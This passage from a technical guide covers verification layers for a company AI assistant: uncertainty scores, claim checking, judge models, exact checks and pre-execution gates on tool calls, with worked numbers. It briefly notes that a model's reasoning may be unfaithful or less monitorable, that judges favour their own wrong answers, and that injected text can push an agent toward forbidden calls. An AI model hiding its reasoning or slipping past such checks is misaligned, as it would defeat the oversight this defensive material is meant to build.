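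Semantic entropy describes the question, but the layer has to decide whether to release a particular answer. The score is 0.90 whether the assistant is about to release "30 days" or "14 days". *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes several alternatives that compare the samples with the answer about to be released. The simplest is the share of samples that agree with that answer, which is 0.6 for "30 days" and 0.1 for "14 days". The paper also converts semantic entropy to a confidence between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which turns 0.90 into 0.61. It calls scores based on token probabilities "white-box", but they are gray-box in the terms used here.

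Most of the cost comes from generating the ten answers. For the company assistant, this costs $7,500 a day at the token count and price used earlier, excluding reasoning tokens. Clustering then compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, in both directions, so ten answers need 18 entailment checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. A small NLI model can do these checks cheaply, although Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

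### Token probabilities

If the endpoint returns logprobs, a layer can score an answer without generating anything more. The raw probability of an answer shrinks with every token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, and forty such tokens have 0.015, although the model was equally sure at each step. The usual correction is the length-normalized log-likelihood, the average over the answer's *T* tokens:

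$$\bar{\ell}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Both answers then score ln 0.9, or −0.105. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction works in practice but has little theoretical justification.

Averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In a ten-token sentence where "60" has a probability of 0.05 and the other nine tokens have 0.99 each, the average negative log-probability is 0.31. A sentence whose ten tokens all have a probability of 0.7 averages 0.36, so this second sentence ranks as riskier. The maximum negative log-probability is 3.0 for the first sentence and 0.36 for the second. In the SelfCheckGPT tests, the maximum was better than the average at finding false sentences (87.5 against 83.2) but worse at finding true ones (50.5 against 54.0).

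Entropy uses the alternatives as well as the chosen token. At position *t*, with *w* running over the vocabulary *V*, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Manakul and colleagues illustrate the entropy of the next token with two sentence openings. Entropy is low after "Lionel Messi is a", where most of the probability can go to "footballer", and high after "John Smith is a", where many professions are plausible. An API that returns only the top few tokens allows only an approximation of this entropy.

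All these scores mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. The assistant could begin its answer with "You", "Employees", "Claims" or "The deadline", and all four lead to the same correct statement. If it begins with "Employees", that token may have a probability of 0.05, the same as the wrong "60" above. Neither the maximum nor the entropy at that position distinguishes the two cases. Clustering by meaning solves this problem but requires more samples.

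*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) trains a small network to detect hallucinations from the pattern of token probabilities over the whole answer. For each token, HALT takes the 20 log-probabilities that the endpoint returns and adds five computed features, including the rank of the chosen token and the entropy among the alternatives. The answer becomes a time series with 25 numbers per step. A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes the series in both directions, averages the 15% of steps with the strongest internal response, and outputs a probability of hallucination.

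The pattern in the logprobs mattered a great deal. On a collection of existing datasets, HALT had a macro-F1 of 0.67 with logprobs from Llama-3.1-8B, while the best classifier that used only summary statistics of the same logprobs scored 0.43. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for wrong answers and one for correct answers, then averages the two. A larger classifier trained on the text of the same answers scored 0.62, so the logprobs carry information that the text alone does not. Answer length explains little of the result, since it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.72 for HALT. On code, however, HALT scored only 0.48, while the entropy among alternatives scored 0.67 by itself.

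Most of these tests used teacher forcing, in which researchers feed an existing answer through a model and record the probability of each token. The answers came from various sources, so Llama usually scored text it had not written. On answers Llama generated itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on one question-answering dataset, 0.65 on another and 0.59 on summaries. Published figures for SelfCheckGPT on the same three datasets are 0.65, 0.91 and 0.68. Because neither method scored higher on all three, a builder cannot choose between them without testing both on the company's own questions.

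When an endpoint hides logprobs, an open model can score the closed model's answers through teacher forcing. The evidence for this method is mixed. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's sentences with LLaMA-30B, average log-probability reached 75.4 at finding errors, barely above the 73.0 for guessing, although average entropy reached 80.8. HALT's results indicate that a trained detector can extract more information from the open model's probabilities. Scoring takes one pass of the open model over each answer, much less computation than generating ten new answers.

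The flagship models from OpenAI and Google no longer return top-token logprobs, although Shapiro and colleagues say most modern APIs do. HALT relies on these logprobs, so it mainly suits companies that host open weights. It also needs labelled answers, about 60,000 in the study, and a new detector for each model. When the researchers applied the Llama detector to logprobs from Qwen 2.5-7B, macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.51 of weighted random guessing. After a change of model, the layer therefore has almost no signal until someone retrains the detector, which takes minutes on one graphics processor.

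### Verbalized confidence

The cheapest signal on a closed API is the model's stated confidence. The prompt can ask for a probability from 0% to 100% after the answer, and the layer uses 1 minus that probability as the risk. Alternatively, a second call can present the question and answer and ask for a verdict. Bouchard and Chauhan describe a version where the same model classifies its own answer as incorrect, uncertain or correct, and software converts this to 0, 0.5 or 1. Where logprobs are available, the layer can read the probability of the word "True" instead of a number the model writes. This method, P(True), had an average AUROC of 0.698 in the semantic entropy study.

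The confidence levels that models state tend to be too high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using Qwen2.5-7B and questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so a well-calibrated model would often have to report low confidence. The table also gives averages over six other datasets not used for training.

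| Model and signal | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| After ordinary training for reasoning, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same trained model, average probability of answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| After training with a calibration reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

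Ordinary training for reasoning rewards the model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. The second row shows what a model would score if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. It would have no ability to rank right answers above wrong ones (0.50), and its calibration error would equal its error rate (0.37). Recalibration would not help it rank them. This evidence comes from one small model and does not establish how well current flagship models state their confidence. A builder can check a model by grading a few hundred of its answers and counting how many different confidence values it gives.

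The third row helps show whether logprobs are still useful after the model has reasoned its way to an answer. Damani and colleagues say this baseline performs poorly because the reasoning inflates the probabilities of the answer tokens. Its calibration is bad, but its AUROC of 0.72 is the highest in that column. On familiar questions, the inflated probabilities still ranked answers well, and a builder could correct their scale with labelled data. This advantage disappeared on the other datasets.

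The fourth row comes from a method called RLCR, which adds a penalty for miscalibration to the reward. If *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* = 0.6 of being correct. Claiming 100% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while claiming 60% gives 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. In general, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. That reward is *p*², so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty could instead lead training to favour wrong answers, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0.

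*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by starting from users' tolerance for risk. Its model abstains when its stated confidence is below a threshold, and averaging the reward over possible thresholds gives the formula above. One stated confidence can then serve users with different thresholds. *ConfTuner* (2025) instead fine-tunes the model with a Brier score computed over the probabilities it gives to the possible confidence tokens.

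*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a weakness in this kind of training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that the model produces. If the model outputs 95% almost every time, training has few examples of 40% to reinforce. The paper proposes CalibSFT, which uses supervised fine-tuning to reshape the model's confidence values before reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues also tried a supervised stage first, using explanations of uncertainty written by another model. It gave the best calibration in their mathematics experiments, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

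A company that hosts open weights can apply these methods, but a customer of a closed API has to work with whatever numbers the provider's training produced.

### Combining confidence with consistency

Token probabilities and repeated samples fail in different ways, so several methods combine them. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, propose a family called CoCoA that multiplies the two. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x* and samples *y*₁ to *y_M*, the risk is

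$$U(y \mid x) = u(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr)$$

Here *u* is an uncertainty score from the token probabilities, such as 1 − *p*(*y* | *x*), and *s* is the similarity in meaning between the answer and a sample, from 0 to 1. Suppose the assistant is about to answer "30 days", which has probability 0.7 and agrees with six of ten samples. If *s* is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, the risk is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the answer were instead "14 days", with probability 0.2 and only one sample agreeing, the risk would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Semantic entropy would give both answers the same score.

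The 1 − *p* version suits only short answers. It is 0.985 for the forty-token answer above, and for longer answers it is nearly 1 however confident the model is, so multiplying by it leaves the inconsistency almost unchanged. The researchers therefore also use −log *p* and length-normalized scores.

The CoCoA evaluation discarded the riskiest answers, up to half of the total, and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 0 means the ordering was no better than random, and 1 means it was perfect. For a Llama model answering questions, CoCoA scored 0.45, against 0.41 for the probability of the answer alone and 0.36 for semantic entropy. For summaries, the scores were 0.38, 0.33 and 0.03. Almost no two summaries of a document mean exactly the same thing, which may explain why semantic entropy was barely better than random there. Adding CoCoA's two parts instead of multiplying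 them worked less well.

Because CoCoA multiplies the token score by the inconsistency between the samples and the answer, its uncertainty score is 0 whenever all samples agree with the answer, however improbable the tokens were. It therefore cannot detect perfectly consistent errors, just as semantic entropy cannot, even when the logprobs point to a problem. Average results don't show this weakness. A builder who expects many such errors should keep the token score as a separate signal. CoCoA needs compute to generate the samples and run the similarity comparisons. A variant, CoCoA Light, needs no samples because it predicts the inconsistency from the model's internal vectors, which makes it a white-box method.

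Weighted averages, the other common approach, avoid the problem with zeros. Bouchard and Chauhan average any set of scores that run from 0 to 1, with weights tuned on graded answers. The combined score usually outperformed the individual scores, but the ranking of the individual scores changed considerably between datasets, so weights tuned on one task may not suit another. Damani and colleagues apply weights to repeated answers instead, counting each answer's vote in proportion to its stated confidence. This helps only if training has made the stated confidence meaningful.

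### Reasoning text

If a deployment returns the model's reasoning, the layer can check the steps as well as the answer. In an example from Shapiro and colleagues, a model counting pieces of fruit includes a carrot in the list, then adds 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 and gets 11. Ordinary software can recompute the sum from these steps and find that it is 10, but a checker given only the answer would have to solve the problem from scratch. Excluding the carrot, which brings the count to the correct 9, requires a check on meaning.

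The text can also show hesitation. If the reasoning moves from 30 days to 60 and back, or reaches 60 before the answer says 30, the layer has reason to check the answer more closely. A model may also reconsider several times before answering a hard question correctly, so these signs need testing on labelled answers before they affect a threshold. *RL-ARC* (2026) makes the signal more explicit by training models on confidence stated in the reasoning as well as in the final prediction. Damani and colleagues have their model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, and hypothesise that this may help calibration carry over to new subjects.

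When a model reasons before answering, each repeated sample has to start from the question and generate new reasoning. If a self-hosted system saves time by reusing one chain of reasoning and resampling only the final sentence, the answers will mostly agree because the chain has already determined the result.

The main difficulty is that reasoning text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model can write a plausible chain for a wrong answer, and a provider's summary may leave out the step that failed. The signal can also change between models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable, meaning it was harder to tell from the reasoning what the model was doing. A check that worked on an earlier model's reasoning should therefore be tested again on its successor. Reasoning that looks sound should not by itself lower the risk score of an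 answer that other signals have flagged.

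## Check answers and tool calls against documents, tests and a second model

Repeated samples, token probabilities and stated confidence all measure how sure the answering model is. If the model learned the old 60-day deadline for expense claims, all three may indicate low risk. A person would find the error by opening the expenses policy.

A verification layer can compare the answer with documents, test it with software that gives exact results, or pass it to a second model. These checks use information from outside the answering model, so they can catch errors that model makes with high confidence.

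### Compare each claim with the documents

An answer can be partly right, so document checks usually work on one claim at a time:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false.
2. The layer collects evidence. It can reuse the documents that the assistant retrieved to write the answer, or run a search of its own.
3. An NLI model, or a language model prompted to do the same job, compares each claim with the evidence.
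4. The layer combines the results into a decision about the whole answer.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) scores support and contradiction separately. With both thresholds at 0.5, a claim is supported if only its support score reaches the threshold and contradicted if only its contradiction score does. It is contested if both do, which can happen when documents disagree, and unknown if neither does.

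Suppose the assistant writes: "Claims are due within 60 days. Each one needs a receipt. Payroll pays approved claims with the next salary." The scores in this example are invented.

| Claim | Closest passage in the policy | Support | Contradiction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims are due within 60 days | "Submit claims within 30 days of purchase" | 0.02 | 0.96 | Contradicted |
| Each claim needs a receipt | "Attach a receipt for every item" | 0.95 | 0.01 | Supported |
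| Payroll pays with the next salary | Nothing about payment dates | 0.08 | 0.04 | Unknown |

Under the strict rule in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which accepts a statement only if all its parts have support, this answer fails. Koomullil's rule gives each claim a weight and releases the answer if

$$W^{+} \ge \theta_e \quad \text{and} \quad W^{-} + W^{\pm} \le \theta_r$$

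where *W*⁺, *W*⁻ and *W*^± are the weighted shares of supported, contradicted and contested claims. With equal weights, *W*⁺ and *W*⁻ are both 1/3, so the answer also fails at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.05. Koomullil would then release the largest set of claims that passes, which here is only the sentence about receipts. The employee asked about the deadline, so it would be more useful to generate a new answer with the 30-day passage in the prompt.

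Koomullil tested the method on questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The method blocked all 264 answers that contained an inserted error and 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. The share of unaltered answers blocked rose to 35% when the entailment model compared each claim with one paragraph at a time, because no single paragraph supported a claim that drew on two. A simpler check that looked only for contradictions caught 97.7% of the errors and blocked 4.4% of the unaltered answers.

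These results probably overstate how well the method works. A panel of three models, including GPT-5, kept only the inserted errors that a majority recognised as contradictions, and GPT-5 also ran the entailment test. Claim checking scored much lower in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, where the best claim splitter, paired with a specialised 7-billion-parameter verifier, reached a balanced accuracy of about 71% over six evaluation settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%.

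### HaluGate: a document check that runs while the user waits

In December 2025 the developers of vLLM, open-source software for serving language models, introduced HaluGate. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* illustrates the problem with an assistant that looks up the Eiffel Tower. The tool returns 1887–1889 and 330 meters, but the model writes that builders finished the tower in 1950 and that it stands 500 meters tall. HaluGate checks such answers in five steps, and its three classifiers are small enough to run on an ordinary processor:

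1. A classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether it calls for facts. Requests for poems, opinions or help with code skip the remaining steps. This takes about 12 ms, and the classifier was right on 96.4% of its validation data.
2. The software extracts the tool results from the conversation, in about 1 ms.
3. A detector reads the tool results, question and answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. It joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into spans such as "500 meters". The median time is 45 ms.
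4. An NLI model compares each span with the tool results, in about 18 ms. It drops the flag if the results entail the span, and otherwise marks the span as contradicted or unverifiable.
5. The software adds a warning to the response's metadata or text, blocks the response, or only logs the result.

All the performance figures are the developers' own. The four median times add up to 76 ms and the four 99th-percentile times to 162 ms, which is the range vLLM advertises. Long documents take longer, and the detector alone needs about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens of context and 365 ms for 16,000. Even that would fit within the one second the company assistant has to spare.

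Accuracy is a bigger limitation than speed. The detector misses nearly half of the unsupported tokens, and a third of its flags are wrong, which gives it an F1 score of 59%. The NLI step can remove wrong flags, but it can't recover missed tokens because it examines only the spans the detector flagged. The post gives no accuracy figure for the two steps together, so a builder should measure this on graded answers before letting HaluGate block anything.

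### Judge models

A judge model is a second language model that assesses the first model's output. It can handle questions that are hard to reduce to entailment, such as whether an answer addresses what the employee asked. It can also be the costly last stage of a cascade or supply labels for testing other detectors.

Bouchard and Chauhan also use their three-way verdict (correct, incorrect or uncertain) with a different model as the judge. They give the judge only the question and the proposed answer, and tell it not to answer the question again. In their tests, judges generally did worse than sampling and token probabilities, but the models were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are now several generations old. Even a newer judge can rely only on what it learned in training if it has no documents, so for the expenses question, the prompt should include the policy.

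The prompt should also state exactly what counts as a pass. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes how judges commonly accept partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement, or add requirements of their own. If an answer has to give both the deadline and the receipt rule, a judge might pass one that gives only the deadline, or fail a complete one because it doesn't link to the policy. Asking for a separate verdict on each requirement makes both mistakes easier to spot.

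Software can also misread a sound verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the first run reported 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and none incorrect, because the program searched each verdict for "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT". Koomullil found that judges limited to 128 output tokens could return nothing because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. He recommends a limit of at least 4,096. The layer must not treat an empty verdict as a pass, and the same applies to missing logprobs.

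vLLM estimates that GPT-4 as a judge takes two to five seconds and costs $0.01 to $0.03 per request. These estimates come from the developers of a competing method, and GPT-4 is an old model, so they are only a rough guide. At those prices, judging all 100,000 of the company assistant's daily answers would cost $1,000 to $3,000.

#### Biases of a single judge

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reviews three well-known biases:

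- **Position.** When a judge compares two answers, swapping their order can change its choice. A layer that compares candidates can ask twice, in both orders, and treat a changed verdict as "not sure". The problem doesn't arise when the judge sees only one answer.
- **Length.** Judges tend to favour longer text. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how verbose a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, against 0.44 for human ratings. This concerns verbosity rather than quality, but it suggests that judges lean heavily on length.
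- **Preference for their own style.** Judges tend to rate their own model's text more highly. This is hard to measure, since the text may really be better.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids that difficulty by using only wrong answers. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. Even after the analysis allowed for lenient judges and harder-to-spot errors, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The company should therefore use a different model to judge the assistant's answers if one is available.

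Judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), these acceptances made up about 60–65% of the mistakes by the three best small judges. A stronger assistant may make this worse. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models often contradict themselves, which helps a judge spot their mistakes, while strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument.

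#### Errors that several judges share

Using several judges helps less than it seems to, because judges make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation between their errors. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ̄, they carry about as much statistical information as

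$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of 0.206, which gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. Banks of other judges gave these results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better response:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
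|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Voting raised their accuracy only about one percentage point above the average judge's. On a second dataset, about safety, their vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge. The mixed bank did better on that dataset, at 71.3%.

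A judge from another developer may still make the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared substantially more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated across developers (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40). *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reported more encouraging results, with the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapping by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

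Whether a 16% overlap in two judges' errors is high depends on how often they err. If the overlap is shared errors divided by all errors that either judge made, 16% is about four times chance for judges that err on 8% of items, but close to chance for judges that err on 30%. It matters more whether the judge misses the assistant's errors, which a builder can measure directly by collecting a few hundred of the assistant's wrong answers and counting how many the judge accepts.

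### Exact checks and machine-checked certificates

Ordinary software can check some properties of an output exactly. These checks need no labelled data and always give the same result for the same input.

| Check | Error that it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation (does a tool call have the right fields and types?) | A missing argument or a value of the wrong type | Whether the value is the one the user meant |
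| Database lookup | An identifier that does not exist | Whether an existing identifier is the right one |
| Recomputed arithmetic | A total that does not follow from its inputs | Whether the inputs are right |
| Unit tests | Code that fails on the tested inputs | What the code does on other inputs |
| Machine-checked proof | A step that does not follow from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold in the world |

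For example, a lookup in the table of stations would have caught the manufacturing assistant's invented identifier, which schema validation would have let through.

An exact check can be wrong when its reference data is incomplete. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested exact checks on 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to an operating system. Two checks tested whether the shell could parse the command and whether the named program existed. Together they caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. Adding a third check, which looked up each option in the program's help text, raised the catch rate to 95.8% but also rejected 10.0% of valid commands, always because the software had failed to extract a real option from the help text. When the check skipped one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it missed no additional errors.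 The median check took 2.55 ms.

Four fifths of the commands in this benchmark were invalid, so 98% of the improved checker's flags were correct. If only 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, and the catch rate and false positive rate stayed the same, 42% of its flags would be correct. Althoubi therefore lets only the parsing and program checks block a command, while the option check produces a warning.

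#### What a certificate can prove

A proof can show that the verification layer followed its own rules. Koomullil attaches a certificate to an answer and verifies it with Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof covers the calculations that surround the language model, and the certificate lists every model judgement it depends on.

| Step | Can a proof establish that it is right? |
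|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | No |
| Decide whether a passage entails a claim | No |
| Establish that the documents are true | No |
| Turn the scores into statuses and weighted totals | Yes |
| Release the answer only if the totals meet the thresholds | Yes |
| Run a tool only if a stated precondition holds | Yes |
| Choose a precondition that expresses what the company wants | No |

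For the expenses answer, Lean can prove that the layer would block it given a contradiction score of 0.96. But if the NLI model had wrongly given the 60-day claim a support score of 0.96, the certificate would be equally valid. The proof protects against faulty or altered verification software, and an auditor can use it to see which model judgements need separate testing. Rechecking a certificate usually takes less than 100 ms. Creating one can require many model calls, and Koomullil gives a rough upper estimate of 5 to 20 times the cost of generating the answer, though he has not measured it.

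### Check a tool call before it takes effect

A wrong tool call may have changed a record or sent a payment before anyone sees it, whereas an employee who receives a wrong answer may still notice the mistake. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checks on the whole plan, checks on each action just before it runs, and checks on the record afterwards. Checking the plan requires the agent to have written one in full. Checking the record afterwards helps with audits but cannot prevent the harm.

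Later checks are also unreliable when an action fails without an error message. Althoubi tested this on edits to Python files. Edits that specified line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files when the file had since shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace never changed the wrong place. They often failed to apply after the file had changed, but the agent then received an error and could try again. A builder can make some actions safer by requiring a format that the software can check against the current state.

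*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what a layer can check before a tool call:

- whether the agent has authorization to use the tool;
- whether the user asked for the action;
- whether the arguments have the right form;
- whether sensitive values come from a trusted source;
- whether the action complies with policy.

Ordinary code can check exactly whether a tool call is authorized and correctly formed, but deciding what the user asked for usually takes a model. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists several agent frameworks that allow such checks to be attached, including Claude Code, Cursor and LangChain. The framework runs the tool only after it receives the result of the check, so the check still applies when malicious text causes the model to request a forbidden call.

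Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how much these checks help. They used a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including cancellations that airline policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool error. The researchers then added four gates, short programs that read the database and reject forbidden changes with a reason. The agent completed 42.0% of tasks with the gates, up from 29.6% without them, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, completion rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

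One gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call and produced nearly all of the gain, while another had a precision of only 5%. The gates added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules. Reddy and colleagues let a call through if a gate crashes, which avoids needless blocks. But for a payment, the company may prefer to stop the call until someone fixes the gate.

A gate enforces only the rules someone has written. In a small test by Koomullil, preconditions blocked 12 of 18 unsafe file operations, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. Of the six operations that the preconditions missed, five were deletions within the permitted number, and the sixth broke a rule the builder had not included for that tool.

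Model-based checks can cover rules that depend on the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that reads the full dialogue and the policy before any call that changes data. If the user has not confirmed a cancellation, for example, it blocks the call and tells the agent to ask. Calls that only read data skip the check, which saves time and money. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a check in which a second model answers "yes" or "no" in a single token, and the action is blocked if the probability of "no" exceeds a threshold set on calibration data. Only the second model has to provide logprobs, so a company can host an open model for the check while its assistant uses a closed API.

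### When the evidence is wrong or missing

If the search returns last year's expenses policy, a document check will mark the correct answer of 30 days as contradicted and the wrong answer of 60 as supported. A judge given the same document will probably make the same mistake, and adding more judges won't help. If the search returns both versions, Koomullil's method can mark the claim as contested, which at least shows that someone needs to decide which document applies.

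The company can reduce this risk by storing a date, an owner and an expiry date with each document, and by removing old versions from the search index. In Koomullil's illustrative clinical example, the layer checks that the patient's chart is no more than 30 days old and the document collection no more than 90. A digital fingerprint of the document collection can detect later changes, but not errors that were there from the start.

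A check should report missing evidence separately from "no contradiction found", because it will also find no contradiction when it has no evidence to compare. HaluGate marks an answer as unverified when the question is factual and no tool has supplied any context. The layer should treat an empty database result the same way until it has confirmed that the identifier exists. For the claim about payment dates, it could search again, ask the payroll team or remove the sentence. The model's own uncertainty is still useful when no document covers a claim, since it may be the only signal available.

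## Train and run a probe on the model's activations

A company that hosts its own model can estimate the risk of an error from the model's activations, without documents or extra samples. It does this with a probe, which it has to train for that model:

1. Collect answers from the model and label each one as right or wrong.
2. Choose the layer and the tokens whose activations the probe will use.
3. Decide how to pool many tokens into one score.
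4. Train the probe on some of the labelled answers and test it on others.
5. Score new answers while the model generates them.

### Collect answers and labels

Questions with a known answer are the easiest to label. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer each question in four benchmarks once, then asked GPT-4o whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. Matching the text would have been cheaper but less reliable. For the expenses question, the reply "60 days, up from 30 days last year" is wrong but contains the correct answer, "30 days", so a text match would label it as right.

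Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, labelled about 15,000 answers from Llama-2-7B without human reviewers. The questions were about Wikipedia passages, some of which did not contain the answer. One set of labels came from rules that accepted an answer if it contained a reference answer or closely resembled one. For unanswerable questions, the rules accepted only phrases such as "cannot determine". The other set came from a second model, Mistral-7B, which judged whether the passage supported each answer. The researchers trained their probes on this second set. When the two sets disagreed, many of the answers were close to the reference but went beyond the passage. A company with little reviewing time could have people check these cases first.

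Random traffic contains few errors. At the company assistant's error rate of 5%, reviewers would have to grade 10,000 answers to find 500 wrong ones. They can find errors faster on topics where the assistant often fails, but the company also needs a random sample to calibrate the finished probe. All answers to the same question should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can score well on the test set by recognising questions from the training set.

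### Choose the layer and the tokens

A probe often works better on an earlier layer than on the last one. When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer, AUROC peaked around layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 28 of 35 in Gemma-3-4B. They suggest that the final layers discard information about confidence because predicting the next token does not require it.

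The best layer also depends on the task. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the most informative layer was near the end of the network for trivia questions, but was an early or middle layer for some questions with a supplied passage. A builder should therefore train a probe on each of several layers and compare them on validation data, because choosing a layer on the test set would make it look better than it is.

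A probe that reads activations at the last token of the question gives a score before the model has written anything. A probe that reads the answer's tokens gives a score later, but those activations also reflect what the model has written.

A probe that scores a whole answer has to combine several tokens. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026), a monitor for answers based on documents, averaged the activations of the eight answer words that a word-frequency measure ranked as most distinctive. This gave an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.884 for the last token alone. But for questions, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that the last token worked better than an average when the probe was a simple network.

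### Train the probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here **h** is the activation, **w** the weights, *b* the constant and *p* the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the calculation. With **h** = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), **w** = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and *b* = −2.2,

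$$z = 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 - 2.2 = 0.6, \qquad p = \sigma(0.6) = 0.65$$

Training looks for the weights that minimize the logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy, over all labelled answers. For one answer, with *y* = 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, the loss is

$$L = -\bigl[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

A score of 0.65 gives a loss of 0.44 if the answer is wrong and 1.04 if it is right. To reduce the loss, the software adds a small multiple of (*y* − *p*)**h** to the weights and the same multiple of (*y* − *p*) to the constant. If the answer is wrong and the multiple is 0.1, the weights become (1.528, −0.543, 2.018), the constant becomes −2.165, and the score for this activation rises to 0.67.

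When wrong answers are rare, a probe can achieve a low loss by giving every answer a low score. Salehmohamed and colleagues counter this by multiplying the loss on wrong answers by *k*, the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For the company assistant, *k* would be 95,000/5,000 = 19. The weighting also inflates the scores. For an answer whose true risk is *p*, the weighted loss is lowest when the probe outputs

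$$q = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

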